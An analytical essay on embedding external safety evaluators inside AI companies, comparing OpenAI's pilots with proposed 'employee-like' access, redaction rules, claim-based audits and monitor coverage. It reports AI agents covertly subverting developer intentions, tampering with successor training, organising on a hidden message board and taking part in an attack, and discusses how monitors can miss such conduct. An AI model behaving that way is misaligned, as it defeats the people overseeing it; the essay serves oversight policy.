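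The design calls for evaluators to examine at least three subjects: the monitoring of agents that work inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models throughout their development. All three concern the company's own use of AI, which ordinary testing before release mostly misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The same argument applies to a model tampering with its successor's training, which could happen months before any release.

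Charnock and colleagues compare the access evaluators should get with that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. They want evaluators to be present continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents. They accept repeated reviews with flexible end dates only as a stopgap for developers that can't yet support a continuous presence. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company hasn't acted on. The company would see each report first and have a narrow right to redact it. One senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to government.

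The events at OpenAI in June support the case for keeping evaluators inside the company continuously. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, staff who had followed up a security alert advised that the test could go on. Evaluators who already had access to such alerts could have questioned that advice, though it is less certain that anyone would have listened. The investigators who came in after the attack, by contrast, spent part of their time negotiating for data.

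Evaluators who are continuously present take up busy employees' time, though Charnock and colleagues hope to reduce this with standard contracts and a company liaison. Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, these evaluators may also grow too trusting unless they rotate.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each assessor will examine. It is based on the announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reinforcement learning, mentioned in METR's row, is training that rewards a model for good results on tasks.

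| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant training data and test results; records of changes to training; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records for that run |
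| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it will study with its own interpretability tools |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a separate assessment of monitoring.

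Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It plans two public reports, one on what training rewarded and another on testing, internal use and detection. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so its report can't come before mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

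Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. It must also approve each person Transluce sends, after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then tell readers what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

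Goodfire's work hardly counts as an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the other three are more useful for judging whether OpenAI's claims are true.

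### Promise and delivery

The next table sets OpenAI's pilots beside what Charnock and colleagues and the Forum ask for, which is a fair reading of "employee-like".

| Term | Employee-like access | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant people | Apollo has a list of approved contacts and can ask for others |
| Internal messages | Whatever comparable employees can read | No access to Slack, the messaging system |
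| Models and records | Everything relevant, unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse | Selected material, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Time on site | Continuous | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | Apollo plans two, Transluce one |
| Redaction | Narrow, and never because a finding is unfavourable | Wider, but assessors can say how it affected their conclusions |
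| Disputes | A senior safety official, then the board, eventually government | For Transluce, a contact person, then executives and the board's safety committee |

OpenAI comes closest on handling disputes, because Transluce can take a disagreement directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete findings. OpenAI falls furthest short on access to staff and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

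Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz concludes the same about the whole programme, and notes that OpenAI presents it as a way of meeting its White House Accord commitments and does not mention Altman's pledge. The programme may meet those commitments, since the Accord's auditor step is so loosely worded, but the omission suggests that OpenAI is now measuring itself against the easier of its two promises.

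OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The first claim is only partly right. The Forum's conditions and the design by Charnock and colleagues had both been public for nearly two months, although nobody had tried either in full.

The pilots are still a large advance on the Hugging Face investigation, in which the researchers spent 18 person-days at OpenAI and could not query the main model. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend around 500 person-days, and they can use some unreleased models.

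Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, and in that respect its promise went further than OpenAI's. The most substantial assessment of Anthropic published since then is METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic shared a lot of non-public data for the study but redacted much of the key evidence.

Anthropic therefore did well on access to records for that study and less well on publication. Still, the study revealed enough to prompt concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, NPR reports, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. But METR was answering a fairly specific question, and one study can't show what permanent access will be like. A better test would be whether evaluators can open an investigation that Anthropic didn't expect, and whether they still have their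 access a year after a harsh report.

### Equal access and least privilege

Giving evaluators the same access as comparable employees conflicts less than it may seem to with least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their task requires. A well-run company applies that rule to its own risk staff. Those employees don't need to copy the weights or switch off the public filters, so an evaluator with equal access couldn't do so either. The Forum asks for access equal to that of "highly privileged employees", but only for the purposes of the evaluation and with an exception for customers' data.

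Evaluators often don't know at the start what their task requires. An employee who finds a strange entry in a log can open the next file or message a colleague, but an evaluator under strict least privilege has to request the file and explain why it matters before reading it.

Lists of approved contacts have the same weakness. Suppose 400 people work on a model, five of them know about a flaw in its monitoring, and the developer approves 20 contacts. If it picked the 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five would be about

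1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%. A developer acting in good faith would do better by approving the monitoring team. But that helps only with problems the developer expects the evaluator to ask about, and a developer acting in bad faith could do worse than random.

Giving evaluators the same access as the company's risk staff can also be too little. If managers have kept bad news from those staff, the evaluators will miss it too. An audit of the company has to cover the risk staff themselves, and may need board minutes that none of them has read. Charnock and colleagues partly address this by letting evaluators ask for anything further and requiring the developer to give reasons if it refuses.

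The two rules conflict much less if they apply to different actions. Evaluators could read whatever comparable employees can read, while least privilege limits what they can change, copy or take out of the building. Most of the technical and physical safeguards that AI companies might borrow from other industries already work this way.

Evaluators could still pass on a training method they had only read about. To limit this risk, a team could divide the work, with one member studying training methods and another studying monitoring. The team would then have equal access even though no single member did. But two people might each hold half of an important finding without realising it, so the team would need a lead who could see both halves. A cooling-off period before joining a competitor would be most worthwhile for the lead. OpenAI's protocols include such periods for its assessors, along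 with disclosure of conflicts of interest.

### Control over publication

Developers have some good reasons for wanting a say in what evaluators publish. If an evaluator finds a way past the monitoring of internal agents, publishing the details at once would help attackers. Details of how a company trains its models could help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. A plaintiff could also use an evaluator's report in court. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the approach OpenAI set out on 22 September, under which developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

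A security flaw justifies delaying publication until the company has fixed it, while a training method may have to stay out of the report permanently. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers worry about reputational damage, but fear of embarrassment doesn't justify either restriction. The Forum would allow redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

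OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is looser, since it lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. Apollo's terms are better on this point because they rule out redacting a finding simply for being unfavourable. But a company can usually find another objection to a finding it dislikes. The right to tell readers how redactions affected the conclusions is a more useful protection. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and Transluce has a similar right.

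Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is probably the most damaging restriction in the agreement. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased model, so under this rule Transluce could have published almost nothing about them. OpenAI may legitimately want to keep rivals from learning about its next products, but it could let Transluce describe a model's behaviour without revealing its capabilities or release date. The safety committee will read the full findings and can press OpenAI's management, but it can't replace public scrutiny.

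The rules are even stricter for information from conversations with employees, which Apollo can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and the company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark.

But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If the list of approved contacts is short, OpenAI could often guess who said it, and employees who realise this will say less. Apollo could reduce the problem by sending OpenAI long lists of statements to confirm, most of them drawn from documents and tests, so that no single statement points to a conversation.

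Another rule could discourage whistleblowers. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This keeps evaluators from learning secrets unrelated to their work, but it also prevents an employee who thinks managers are hiding a danger from discreetly telling the evaluators. An exception for safety concerns would fix this with little downside for OpenAI, and the European Central Bank's inspectors already work without such a rule.

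### Audits built around claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. OpenAI uses similar language, defining a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, stated with its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.

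Apollo's main concern is subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
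4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

Working from claims helps settle how much access evaluators need. They need logs of all internal use to check the third claim, and training data and records of what the training rewarded to check the first. If the developer refuses to share the logs, the evaluators can report that the third claim lacks support, which is much more useful to readers than a general complaint about access.

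A small change in wording can weaken a claim. Apollo's original version of the fourth claim is that such reasoning would be detected, while OpenAI's is that it would be "detectable". If a company had a monitor that recognised the reasoning perfectly but ran it on only half of its agents, the reasoning would be detectable, but any that occurred in the other half would go unnoticed.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, deal with this by splitting the claim. Among their six claims are that monitors cover all internal uses, that they would detect an agent operating without permission, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last is a real worry because companies often build monitors from their own models. Suppose a monitor catches 47 of 50 staged attacks, or 94%, but covers only 80% of the company's agents. If attacks are equally likely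 everywhere, the company would detect about

0.80 × 0.94 ≈ 0.75

or 75% of them. An evaluator who tested only the monitor would report 94%. The coverage figure has to come from records of which agents are running and which of them the monitor watches.

Developers may choose claims they know they can meet, just as a vague safety framework makes the Illinois audit easier to pass. Apollo's pilot partly avoids this because Apollo published its four claims more than six weeks before the agreement. A harder problem is that nobody makes claims about dangers they haven't thought of. OpenAI probably didn't claim in advance that its agents wouldn't set up a message board and organise themselves on it. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to look for "unknown unknowns" as well, so it would be sensible to leave part of each assessment without an assigned claim.

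### Whether access leads to evidence and oversight

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure the results of this access are useful. Its title makes a good point, because an evaluator could spend months in a developer's offices without running any test that would have come out differently at a less careful company.

The amount of material makes this worse. Six people who each read 100 transcripts a day would read 48,000 in 80 working days. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts when it looked for its own security incidents, and the six could read only about one in 10,000 of a collection that size. They would have to leave most of the reading to AI systems, which proved unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation.

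This is a reason to design assessments better rather than to offer less access. Two improvements are possible only with access to the logs. Evaluators can say in advance which result would count against the developer, and they can publish how many planted fake incidents they found. If they report no signs of sabotage but missed 12 of 20 planted incidents, readers will know that the result offers little reassurance.

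Good evidence still doesn't guarantee that anything will change. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Oversight in the usual sense requires someone who can make the company act. Amodei described Anthropic's commitment as unilateral, and a company can usually withdraw such a commitment freely. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, as published, doesn't oblige OpenAI to act on the findings. Apollo similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions about developing new models.

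The best defence of the voluntary programmes is that the law offers little better yet. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act may never pass. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier companies. In the meantime, evaluators and companies can find out which terms work, and legislators can copy them. But companies that write the first terms may also set what counts as normal, which is a good reason to object to weak terms now.

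Until there is a law, publicity is the main way to pressure a company that ignores its evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a response to each assessment, stating which recommendations they will adopt and how, and then report on their progress. This would take little effort and reveal no secrets beyond those in the evaluators' report. It would also give the board committees that the Accord requires something specific to check.

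### Many auditors with less access

A different approach would give many independent groups more limited access. Such groups don't depend on an invitation to anyone's offices, they can publish everything they see, and a company can't easily win over all of them. They would also bring more varied methods. Suppose a single embedded team has a 60% chance of finding some flaw in a public model, and each of 20 outside groups has only a 10% chance. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

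1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%, well above the embedded team's.

These figures are invented, and the calculation favors the outside groups because it assumes they don't all overlook the same things. If all 20 used the same popular set of test prompts, their combined chance of finding a flaw would be closer to that of a single group. If a flaw never shows up in a public model's outputs, each group's chance of finding it is zero, and adding groups doesn't help. No number of outside testers could have found the message board at OpenAI in May or judged the decision to carry on in June.

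Outside groups are therefore well placed to find biases, dangerous answers and ways around public filters, while embedded evaluators are needed to examine internal agents, training and the company's decisions. In a letter signed by more than 100 people, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, let them say publicly where they disagree, and also give independent researchers broader access.

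Developers can't easily reject the second request by citing secrecy. Most of the leaks they fear from embedded evaluators come from access to training methods, internal documents and unreleased models, and outside groups don't need any of these to test a public product. Those groups mainly need legal and technical safe harbors and enough computing credits to run their tests.
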